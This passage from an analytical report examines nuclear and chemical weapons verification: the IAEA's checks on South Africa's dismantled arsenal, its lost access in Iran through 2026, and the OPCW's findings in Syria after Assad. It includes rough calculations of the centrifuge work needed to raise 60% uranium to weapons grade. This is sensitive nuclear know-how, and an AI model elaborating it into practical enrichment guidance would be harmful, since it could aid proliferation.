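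The most useful evidence was again paperwork. The organisation that enriched the uranium and the arms company that built the bombs had each recorded the transfers between them. An audit showed that all the highly enriched uranium sent to the arms company had come back. The South Africans had also kept some bomb components and "build-history" logbooks, and the identification numbers on the components matched those in the logbooks. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could read Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault checking the papers against one another.

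The programme's records were incomplete. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first bomb, which was built for a demonstration test, or how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used. Most of the classified documents were also gone. De Klerk's government had ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993 and finished it on 23 March, the day before his speech.

The inspectors themselves wanted the remaining design records destroyed so that nobody could use them to build the bombs again. Perricos recalls filling large trucks with paper and burning it in the desert. Governments that later doubted the finding could not repeat the check on the bomb parts. Perricos's notes went into a safe at the IAEA, and he does not know what became of them.

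### Why the doubt was acceptable

Perricos told PNNL that the more open a state is, the more uncertainty inspectors can tolerate. South Africa had promised in writing to let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and they had used that access. The IAEA holds more generally that inspectors cannot effectively check whether a declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation from the state.

Openness is evidence of a full declaration only if a state that was hiding something would be less likely to be open. Iraq also opened every site the nuclear inspectors asked to see in 2002 and 2003, and the United States still did not believe it. But Iraq did so under threat of invasion, and could not produce good records of the chemical and biological weapons it had destroyed. South Africa came forward voluntarily, when it had little use for a bomb. Stumpf explains that the threat on its borders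 had eased in the late 1980s and the weapons had become a liability.

A book published in 1995 claimed that South Africa had made 24 devices and moved some to Israel, according to South African History Online's *A book claims that SA's Nuclear weapons programme has continued since 1993*. President Nelson Mandela disagreed. Cochran calculates that the plant made enough uranium for 12 Hiroshima-type bombs, so 24 would have needed about twice as much. A more efficient design could have used less, but the IAEA found that South Africa had only been researching such a design. Asked in Parliament to request an investigation into hidden warheads, a British minister replied that the IAEA had confirmed South Africa's status in 1993 (Hansard (1995)).

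South Africa kept the uranium. Birch and Smith (2015), in *US unease about nuclear weapons fuel takes aim at a South African vault*, put the remaining stock at roughly 485 pounds (220 kg), after years of use to make medical isotopes. That would be enough for about three gun-type bombs, based on Cochran's figures. The IAEA can verify that the uranium is in peaceful use, but South Africa could in theory still use it to rebuild an arsenal.

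### What the Additional Protocol adds

Inspectors in South Africa depended on the government's voluntary cooperation, because no rule required it to keep such old records or open an air force range. The IAEA could introduce some of its reforms after Iraq under existing agreements, but the others needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol of 1997.

A state with a protocol in force must declare its uranium mines, the purpose of every building on its nuclear sites, and its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, as well as its stock of nuclear material. It must also declare enrichment research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge rotors. In 1992 South Africa showed inspectors an abandoned centrifuge laboratory and a uranium ore plant, although it did not have to put either on its list. Under a protocol, a state must declare both kinds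 of activity.

The protocol also gives inspectors access to more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can use this access to look for undeclared work or to resolve a question about the state's reports, but they cannot search wherever they like. Outside the places a state has declared, they mostly take environmental samples. If the state cannot let them into one of these places, it must try to offer another way to answer their question.

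An inspector takes an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory then checks the cloth for the uranium dust that escapes during enrichment. The laboratory can pick out single particles and measure their isotopes. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 80% must have come from an enrichment plant. Particles can remain for years after the equipment has gone, even if someone has cleaned the building.

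Swabs would have been a good way to show that South Africa had highly enriched uranium, which it admitted, but they could not have replaced the logbooks. A particle shows how far someone enriched the uranium, not how many kilograms they made. The particle may also have come from elsewhere on second-hand equipment, and an inspector has to know which building to swab.

States can choose whether to accept a protocol, and some stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

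### The broader conclusion

South Africa waited a long time for the broader conclusion, the IAEA's finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It adopted its protocol in September 2002 and first received the conclusion in the IAEA's statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. That was about 19 years after its safeguards agreement and 17 years after the agency had accepted its account of the bomb programme. The conclusion was not available for the first 11 of those 19 years because South Africa had no protocol.

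The statement for 2024 covers 182 states with comprehensive agreements. The figures published by Nuclear Engineering International divide them as follows.

| What the IAEA concluded for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; protocol in force, search for undeclared material not finished | 61 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; no protocol in force | 31 |
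| No conclusion, because an outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material limits what the agency can check | 15 |

The 75 states in the first row make up 41% of the total. Morocco was the only newcomer. The first two rows add up to 136 states, but 137 had protocols, so the other one must be among the 15 in the last row.

The 2025 figures in the Egyptian press, 75 and 63, suggest that the number of broader conclusions did not grow. They add up to 138, the number of states the IAEA counted with both agreements in force in June 2025.

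The conclusion is a judgement that a wide search found nothing, and the South African case shows how little such wording can rule out. In 1992, before the protocol existed, the team found "no evidence" that South Africa's lists were incomplete. Six months later, the government revealed a bomb programme. The finding was correct about the uranium, but anyone who took it to mean that South Africa had never built a bomb was wrong. Inspectors now have more information and better access, but they still rely on judgement to estimate their chance of finding a hidden plant.

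Even a very reliable method would probably get at least one of so many states wrong. If each of the 75 conclusions had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be only 47%. A government worried about one neighbour could still be largely reassured by 99%, but it should not treat the whole list as proven.

### Different checks for different states

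Since the 1990s the IAEA has increasingly assessed a state's nuclear programme as a whole instead of one plant at a time. It uses this assessment to draw up an inspection plan for that state, called a "state-level approach". By 2014 it had such plans for 53 states, all of which had already received the broader conclusion.

Critics object that this gives the agency's staff too much discretion. Two states with similar reactors could face different inspections because officials trust one more than the other, and a state might not be able to find out why. Several governments questioned the policy at the agency's board in 2013, and the director general answered in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

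He replied that the approach creates no new rights or duties, and that staff follow uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. Measuring nuclear material remains central, and the agency consults each state about inspections on its territory. The plans may differ only because of listed factors, such as a state's nuclear industry, its own accounting system and how it cooperates with the agency. He also argued that inspectors work better when they pursue a technical objective than when they repeat the same tasks mechanically everywhere.

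The reply answers the legal objection better than the practical one. Uniform procedures make it harder to single out a state for political reasons, but officials still have to judge how cooperative a government has been. South Africa benefited from such a judgement in 1993, when its openness helped persuade officials to accept a large measurement error. A fixed checklist would be fairer in one sense, but a state that knows where inspectors will go can work elsewhere, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha.

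## Iran: what inspectors know once access ends

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day and knew the size of its uranium stock to within a few kilograms. Israel and the United States then bombed many of those facilities. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, by mid-November 2026 the agency could not verify where the most highly enriched uranium was or what state it was in. Inspectors had lost track of Iran's centrifuges years earlier.

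### Sites that others revealed

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium and are well suited to making plutonium. The rules Iran followed at the time required it to send the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not yet a violation. But Iran had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran renovated the building before letting inspectors take swabs there in 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

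NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, an article from an Iranian-American advocacy group, recounts what followed. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it did not. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. A few days later, the American, British and French leaders announced they already knew about it.

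Inspectors confirmed what was at these sites, but the first lead usually came from exiles or foreign intelligence. This suggests that routine visits to declared sites were unlikely to uncover undeclared ones. The list is not enough to estimate how unlikely, because it includes only sites that somebody eventually found.

### What the 2015 deal added

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, as it had between 2003 and 2006, and to accept monitoring that went beyond it.

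The IAEA installed instruments at Natanz that measured enrichment continuously. A detector on a pipe counted gamma rays from the uranium-235 in the gas, while other sensors measured pressure and temperature, which show the total amount of gas. Together, these measurements give the enrichment level. An inspector who takes samples every few weeks could miss a short run at a higher level, but continuous measurement should record it.

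The agency also monitored the workshops where Iran made rotor tubes and other centrifuge parts. These parts contain no uranium, so ordinary material accounting does not cover them. Cameras and seals in the workshops let inspectors keep a running count of centrifuges, so Iran would have needed a secret centrifuge factory to equip a secret enrichment plant.

The deal also set a 24-day limit on disputes over access. If Iran did not want inspectors to enter a suspicious site, it had 14 days to reach a solution with them. A commission of the deal's members then had seven days to decide by majority vote, and Iran had three more to comply. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to empty a building. The swabs from Kalaye suggest that Iran would have struggled to remove every trace of uranium in that time. It would have had a much better chance of hiding work that used no uranium, such as explosives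 tests or the manufacture of centrifuge parts.

### Losing count of the centrifuges

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the centrifuge workshops. Cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the deal was restored, which it never was. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor at Natanz.

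If inspectors lose track of uranium, they can measure it again, provided that it is all still there. Counting centrifuges again would show them only the machines that Iran chose to present. To work out whether there were others, they would need to solve

machines elsewhere = stock in February 2021 + machines made since − machines installed − machines scrapped

The cameras were meant to show how many centrifuges Iran made. Without them, inspectors would have to rely on Iran's factory records, its purchases of materials such as carbon fibre, and interviews with staff. Inspectors in South Africa used logbooks for a similar purpose, but they could check those against the uranium that the plant had left behind. A centrifuge that has never run leaves no uranium to measure or particles to swab. Even if Iran handed over the old recordings now, they would cover only the period of about 16 months before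 it took the cameras down.

The IAEA says it can give no information on how many centrifuges Iran has or whether Iran is still making them (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, June 2026).

### The last inventory

Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants after 2022, so their uranium figures remained reliable. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025, when the Israeli attacks began, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records.

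Dividing the uranium-235 in this stock by the 25 kg in a significant quantity gives

440.9 kg × 0.6 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

The common figure of ten bombs comes from Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has warned that this stock could be enough for ten bombs, but added that this does not mean Iran has one, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026). Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas. That came to at most about six more significant quantities, counting 75 kg of uranium-235 as one significant quantity for the part enriched to less than 20% and 25 kg for the rest.

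Davenport (2025) notes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that a bomb could use 60% enriched uranium directly but would be large and unwieldy, so Iran would more likely enrich it to about 90% first. Most of the work of reaching 90% is already done by the time uranium is at 60%. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60%, and then only about four more to reach 90%.

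By a rough calculation, this last step would need few centrifuges. Under ideal conditions, turning 49 kg of 60% uranium into one significant quantity at 90%, with the leftover uranium at 20%, would take about 62 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If each centrifuge does five units a year, 100 of them would finish in about six and a half weeks. Iran had installed more than 10,000 centrifuges before the strikes, so a count that missed 1% of them could leave out enough for this step.

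### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency immediately asked to see it and Iran agreed to a visit on 13 June, but the agency cancelled it when the attacks began. No inspector has been inside the plant. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA reported in November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

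The agency might have known about the plant much earlier if Iran had applied modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021. The IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to do so, and that no other state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities refuses to apply the rule. With earlier notice, inspectors could have compared the building with its plans during construction and installed cameras before any centrifuge ran.

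Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Grossi has said that much of the 60% uranium is probably in the same complex. If both are right, Iran may have its most valuable uranium and a place to enrich it close together underground. The plant could equally be an empty hall or a ruin. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks had also hit the plant, but did not say whether it had contained uranium.

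### Seventeen months without a measurement

Inspectors left Iran at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in late August. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for all declared sites, including the bombed ones. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited each of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction.

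Inspectors had not visited any of the bombed facilities when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Since then Iran has admitted them only to the Bushehr power station. Bushehr burns Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so they can learn almost nothing there about Iran's uranium enriched to 60%.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency warned Iran in July 2025 that the monthly check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue. By 13 November 2026, when Grossi sent the board his latest report, the agency had gone 17 months without a check. He wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge of this uranium more than a year earlier and was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material.

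If inspectors return, Iran will have to declare what uranium is left, and inspectors will have to measure it and explain any difference from the June 2025 estimate, which could be very difficult. About 42 kg of 60% uranium, less than a tenth of the stock, contains a significant quantity. If Iran reported that bombing had destroyed a tenth of its uranium, inspectors would need to find the remains to rule out that enough for a weapon had gone elsewhere. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so some of it may now be residue in rubble, which is much harder to measure than the contents of a sealed cylinder.

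### Why "cannot verify" does not mean "diverted"

The November report does not prove that Iran has moved uranium into a weapons programme, though it is easy to misread that way. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian version, pointed this out. Tabnak has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right. Inspectors who cannot search have no chance of detecting such a move, so the lack of a finding is no reason to raise or lower the original estimate.

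Iran's refusal to allow a search might still be evidence that it diverted uranium, if states that had done so would be more likely to refuse than states that hadn't. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran diverted uranium, and that 95% of states that had diverted it would refuse access. If 80% of innocent states would also refuse after being bombed, Iran's refusal raises the chance only to 23%. If only 20% of innocent states would refuse, it raises the chance to 54%. How much to infer from the refusal therefore depends on whether Iran's stated reasons are believable.

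Governments also begin with different suspicions. The European Union told the IAEA's board in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (EEAS, 2026) that Iran had no credible civilian justification for producing so much highly enriched uranium. That is a reason to suspect that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb, but it does not help determine whether the uranium has moved since June 2025.

### What satellites can see

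Without access, the agency studies commercial satellite images. In March 2026, these showed damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz. They also showed severe damage to a heavy-water plant two days after Iran reported an attack on it. Images from earlier that year showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels.

The vehicles could have been bringing material to seal the tunnels or taking uranium out. The entire stock of uranium enriched to 60% weighs about 650 kg as uranium hexafluoride, so a few trucks could carry it in its containers. In his February report, Grossi also noted activity at the bombed enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, and said the agency could not confirm its nature or purpose without going there.

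His other remarks about the uranium are also cautious. In June 2026 he spoke of a "widespread impression" that it was still where it had been before the strikes. The IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That would be a little under half of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

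In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Satellites would probably detect an attempt to rebuild a plant as large as Natanz, but would be much less likely to detect 100 centrifuges starting up in an existing tunnel.

### Inspections under threat of attack

Iran argues that the United States and Israel have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Grossi's February 2026 report is dated the day before the second war began. One day is too short for either document to have prompted such a large operation, but both may have made the attacks easier to justify.

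Iran's concern about future attacks is harder to dismiss. Its safeguards agreement requires a "special report" after events such as attacks or earthquakes, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The report must describe the condition and location of the nuclear material. If the report leaked, an attacker could use it to choose targets. In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody disclosed or misused the information the agency held. The agency promised to protect all confidential information. Iran has some reason to doubt such promises, since intelligence services benefited from the inspections in Iraq in the 1990s.

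By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a deal that would have worked in 2015 may be impossible now. The threat of attack has reduced how much Iran is willing to reveal, and because records are missing, inspectors need more access to reach the same level of confidence.

Iran wrote to the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that the required cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. He has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, for example by examining the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the site.

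In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) also told the board, on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents a visit. They may be right about radiation and rubble, but Iran also fears another bombing, and the IAEA cannot promise that there won't be one. The agency has the stronger legal argument, but that does not make it any safer for Iran to report where its uranium is when one of the four governments demanding that report has bombed the country.

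The threat of attack does not explain everything that Iran has withheld. Inspectors worked at Bushehr in June 2026, even though Iran had reported attacks on the site in March and April. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years before the 2025 strikes, and the agency was asking about undeclared uranium even before that.

### The referral and after

According to Tabnak's version of the November report, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026. It provided that a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over.

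On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The agency's statute requires this referral after a finding of non-compliance, but the board had postponed it for more than a year. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites and predates the dispute over the bombed facilities.

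Russia and China can veto any action by the UN Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the IAEA's referral of Iran to the Council "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The American ambassador to the IAEA defended the referral as a way to show that safeguards obligations are not optional, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

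Iran has responded to earlier board votes by reducing inspectors' access. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, the month of its first referral. It removed the cameras in June 2022 as the board criticised it over undeclared sites, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement in November 2025, on the day the board passed a resolution criticising it. After the September 2026 vote, Iran continued to admit inspectors to Bushehr, but it had little other access left to withdraw.

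When the board met again in November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Grossi proposed gradual, technical steps towards normal inspections. A few days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

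## Syria and the chemical weapons inspectorate

While inspectors in Iran were losing access, chemical weapons inspectors in Syria were gaining it. For a decade they had told governments that they could not confirm what President Bashar al-Assad's government had declared. After that government fell in December 2024, the new government let them into places they had never been able to enter. In May 2026 they found chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's officials had never reported.

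The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 1997, the convention has banned its members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons and has required them to declare and destroy any they have. Governments failed to agree on a similar inspectorate for biological weapons.

### Stockpiles and factories

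Inspectors can verify the destruction of a declared stockpile thoroughly because they know what should be there and can watch until it is gone. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared. Joanna Roper acknowledged the achievement on Britain's behalf in her *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*.

Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so the OPCW also inspects ordinary industry. The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, and a state may hold them only in small amounts for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 and loosest for Schedule 3. Other rules cover plants that make unscheduled chemicals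 but have similar equipment.

Between April 1997 and June 2014, the OPCW carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. By then its inspectors had visited about 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites on members' lists. On these routine visits, inspectors rely on the host's cooperation and check that the site matches its declaration. Routine visits do not cover sites that a state has left off its list.

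### An inspection nobody had requested

The Convention allows challenge inspections to look for undeclared sites. A member that suspects another can ask the OPCW to send inspectors to any place in that country, declared or not. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes this as "any time, any place". The suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

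The Convention balances this with managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking for listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings rather than see them all. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has complied. The host can also wait up to 108 hours after the team enters the country before opening the site. In that time it could remove documents or a few bombs, though removing every chemical trace would be harder.

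By 2021, almost 25 years after the Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention but had not requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes such a request as uncharted territory.

One explanation is that governments had less confrontational options. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of shortfalls through means such as informal clarification and technical assistance. The OPCW's staff also cannot start an investigation themselves, as the Director-General reminded members (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). A government has to make the accusation, and may have to reveal intelligence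 and face a similar request in return.

The inspection may also find nothing. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a state has a hidden stock, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. After an empty search the government should still be 51% sure, but the accused state could claim that the inspection had cleared it.

### Thirteen hundred tonnes

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from at least 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. To avert American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September, and the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to dismantle Syria's declared arsenal.

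Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production facilities and 26 locations. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations oversaw the removal of the chemicals in 2014, during a civil war. Other countries then destroyed the chemicals, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. The operation was a complete success, measured against what Syria had declared.

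### A decade of open questions

In 2014 the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to establish whether Syria's declaration was complete. Syria repeatedly amended the declaration as the team asked questions, but its answers often raised new ones. The team and its successor have opened 26 issues and closed only seven. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or whose fate nobody has verified. According to a United Nations summary, a speaker told the Security Council in 2023 that the whereabouts of several hundred tons of agent were unclear.

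Some of the best evidence came from sites that Syria had declared. Samples from two of them contained traces or signs of undeclared agents. Syria could not explain them adequately, so the OPCW opened two more issues in July 2024. The UK government's *The whole Council must oppose the use of chemical weapons* says the traces may indicate undeclared full-scale production. It adds that 150 technical meetings had failed to settle the outstanding issues.

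Iraq showed that gaps in a country's accounts do not prove that it is hiding weapons. Traces of a chemical agent are better evidence, because they are unlikely to turn up where nobody has handled the agent, unless someone has contaminated the samples.

Syria also made the team's investigation harder. In 2021 the OPCW proposed holding talks in Damascus in May, but Syria did not reply until August, when it suggested October. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria then refused a visa to a team member who had visited several times over seven years. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, by contrast, could choose their own staff.

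### Attacks after disarmament

Chemical attacks continued after the declared stockpile had left Syria. In 2018 the OPCW's members set up an Investigation and Identification Team to determine who was responsible. In its first report, in 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah on three days in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

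If the finding is right, Syria either kept some sarin or its ingredients after 2013 or made more, so the sarin attacks are strong evidence that its declaration was incomplete or out of date. The chlorine attack is much weaker evidence of a hidden stock, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that Syria could legally hold for peaceful purposes. By January 2026 the team had identified the perpetrators in seven cases, most of them attacks by Assad's forces. Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* covers the latest finding, the first made with the Syrian government's cooperation.

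In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, and to resolve the open issues. According to HSToday, the Council also ordered inspections twice a year at two sites linked to the attacks, including the Shayrat airbase. Syria met none of the demands, and in April 2021 OPCW members suspended its voting rights and some other privileges. In May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for conditions to be safe enough for the inspections the Council had ordered.

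### What inspectors found after Assad

The OPCW has information that over 100 locations beyond the 26 on Syria's list may have been involved in chemical weapons work. Between March 2025 and May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 of them, took 19 samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. By May 2026 the OPCW thought that Syria might have been obliged to declare at least four of the visited locations.

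Some difficulties remained despite the new government's cooperation. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors had to leave on 17 March 2026, after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel made Syria more dangerous.

They returned that spring, and in May searched several high-priority sites near the coast and in central Syria, where they found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*, a German-language news report, says some of the munitions resembled those used at Ghouta in 2013 and at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, counted more than 70 rockets and bombs and said the finds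 included ingredients for sarin. The OPCW has confirmed the undeclared munitions, but Katoub's count comes only from the Syrian side.

In June, Syria added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites to its declaration. Its foreign minister later listed the storage sites among the things Assad had concealed. But Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described them as places where Syria was keeping the new finds. If she is right, the two sites are not evidence of concealment under Assad.

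In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, all of them empty. These were the first chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision in Syria since 2014.

| | Declared under Assad | Found or added after his fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes, all destroyed | One more chemical declared; two agents found in buried barrels |
| Production facilities | 27, all destroyed | One more declared |
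| Locations | 26 | Over 100 more suspected |
| Munitions | The declared munitions, all destroyed | Dozens of bombs and rockets found, of which 42 empty bombs have been destroyed |

The undeclared material confirmed so far is small compared with the 1,300 tonnes removed in 2014, so the removal greatly reduced what Assad could use but did not disarm him completely. He declared 27 of the 28 production facilities now known, or 96%, and any further discovery would lower that share. Even 96% is not very reassuring, because a government that wants to keep a capability will choose which facility to omit.

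Russia disputes this history. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the OPCW in September 2026 of searching for "so-called concealed elements" in order to blame the former government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The May finds make it hard to deny that concealed elements existed. He has a better case for asking for evidence about each attack, since finding a type of bomb in a store does not establish who dropped one on a particular day.

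### A true statement and an incomplete list

Syria finished shipping out its declared chemicals in 2014, and their verified destruction followed. The OPCW never said that Syria no longer had chemical weapons, though a listener could easily have concluded this. It told governments month after month that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. The IAEA had given no such warning about undeclared work in its reports on Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The OPCW's doubts about Syria turned out to be justified, but they were not enough to locate the bombs. Inspectors also needed access, documents and witnesses, and they obtained enough of these only after the government changed.

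The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In May its staff had reported that Syria had still not completed any of the measures demanded in 2020, but members had decided in November 2025 that the Council could restore the rights based on progress. The vote therefore reflected members' view of the new government's cooperation and did not confirm that its declaration was complete.

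The OPCW plans to visit all the suspected sites, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria counted 32 visits in the 15 months or so to early June 2026. At that pace, visiting the remaining sites would take more than two and a half years, even if each visit so far had been to a different site. At least four of the roughly 20 sites visited earlier may need to be declared. If the unvisited sites are similar, about a dozen more might need to be declared. This estimate is rough because inspectors have been choosing sites by importance and safety, not at random.

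Some questions may never be answered. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and land mines still block access to some sites. Israel bombed sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep his remaining chemical weapons from extremists. Anything left in the rubble will be harder to identify and count. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes Katoub, who told an interviewer that he did not believe Syria would ever have a "100-percent accurate declaration".

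In November 2026, inspectors identified more equipment that had probably been used to make or deliver chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that late that month Syria asked the OPCW for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and destruction, so that it could return to ordinary membership. By then Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. The OPCW will have to decide how much doubt it can accept, as the IAEA did in South Africa, but with far less complete records.

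## Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined, but no inspectorate checks that they comply. The convention has only a small support office in Geneva, which organises meetings and helps governments with paperwork. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

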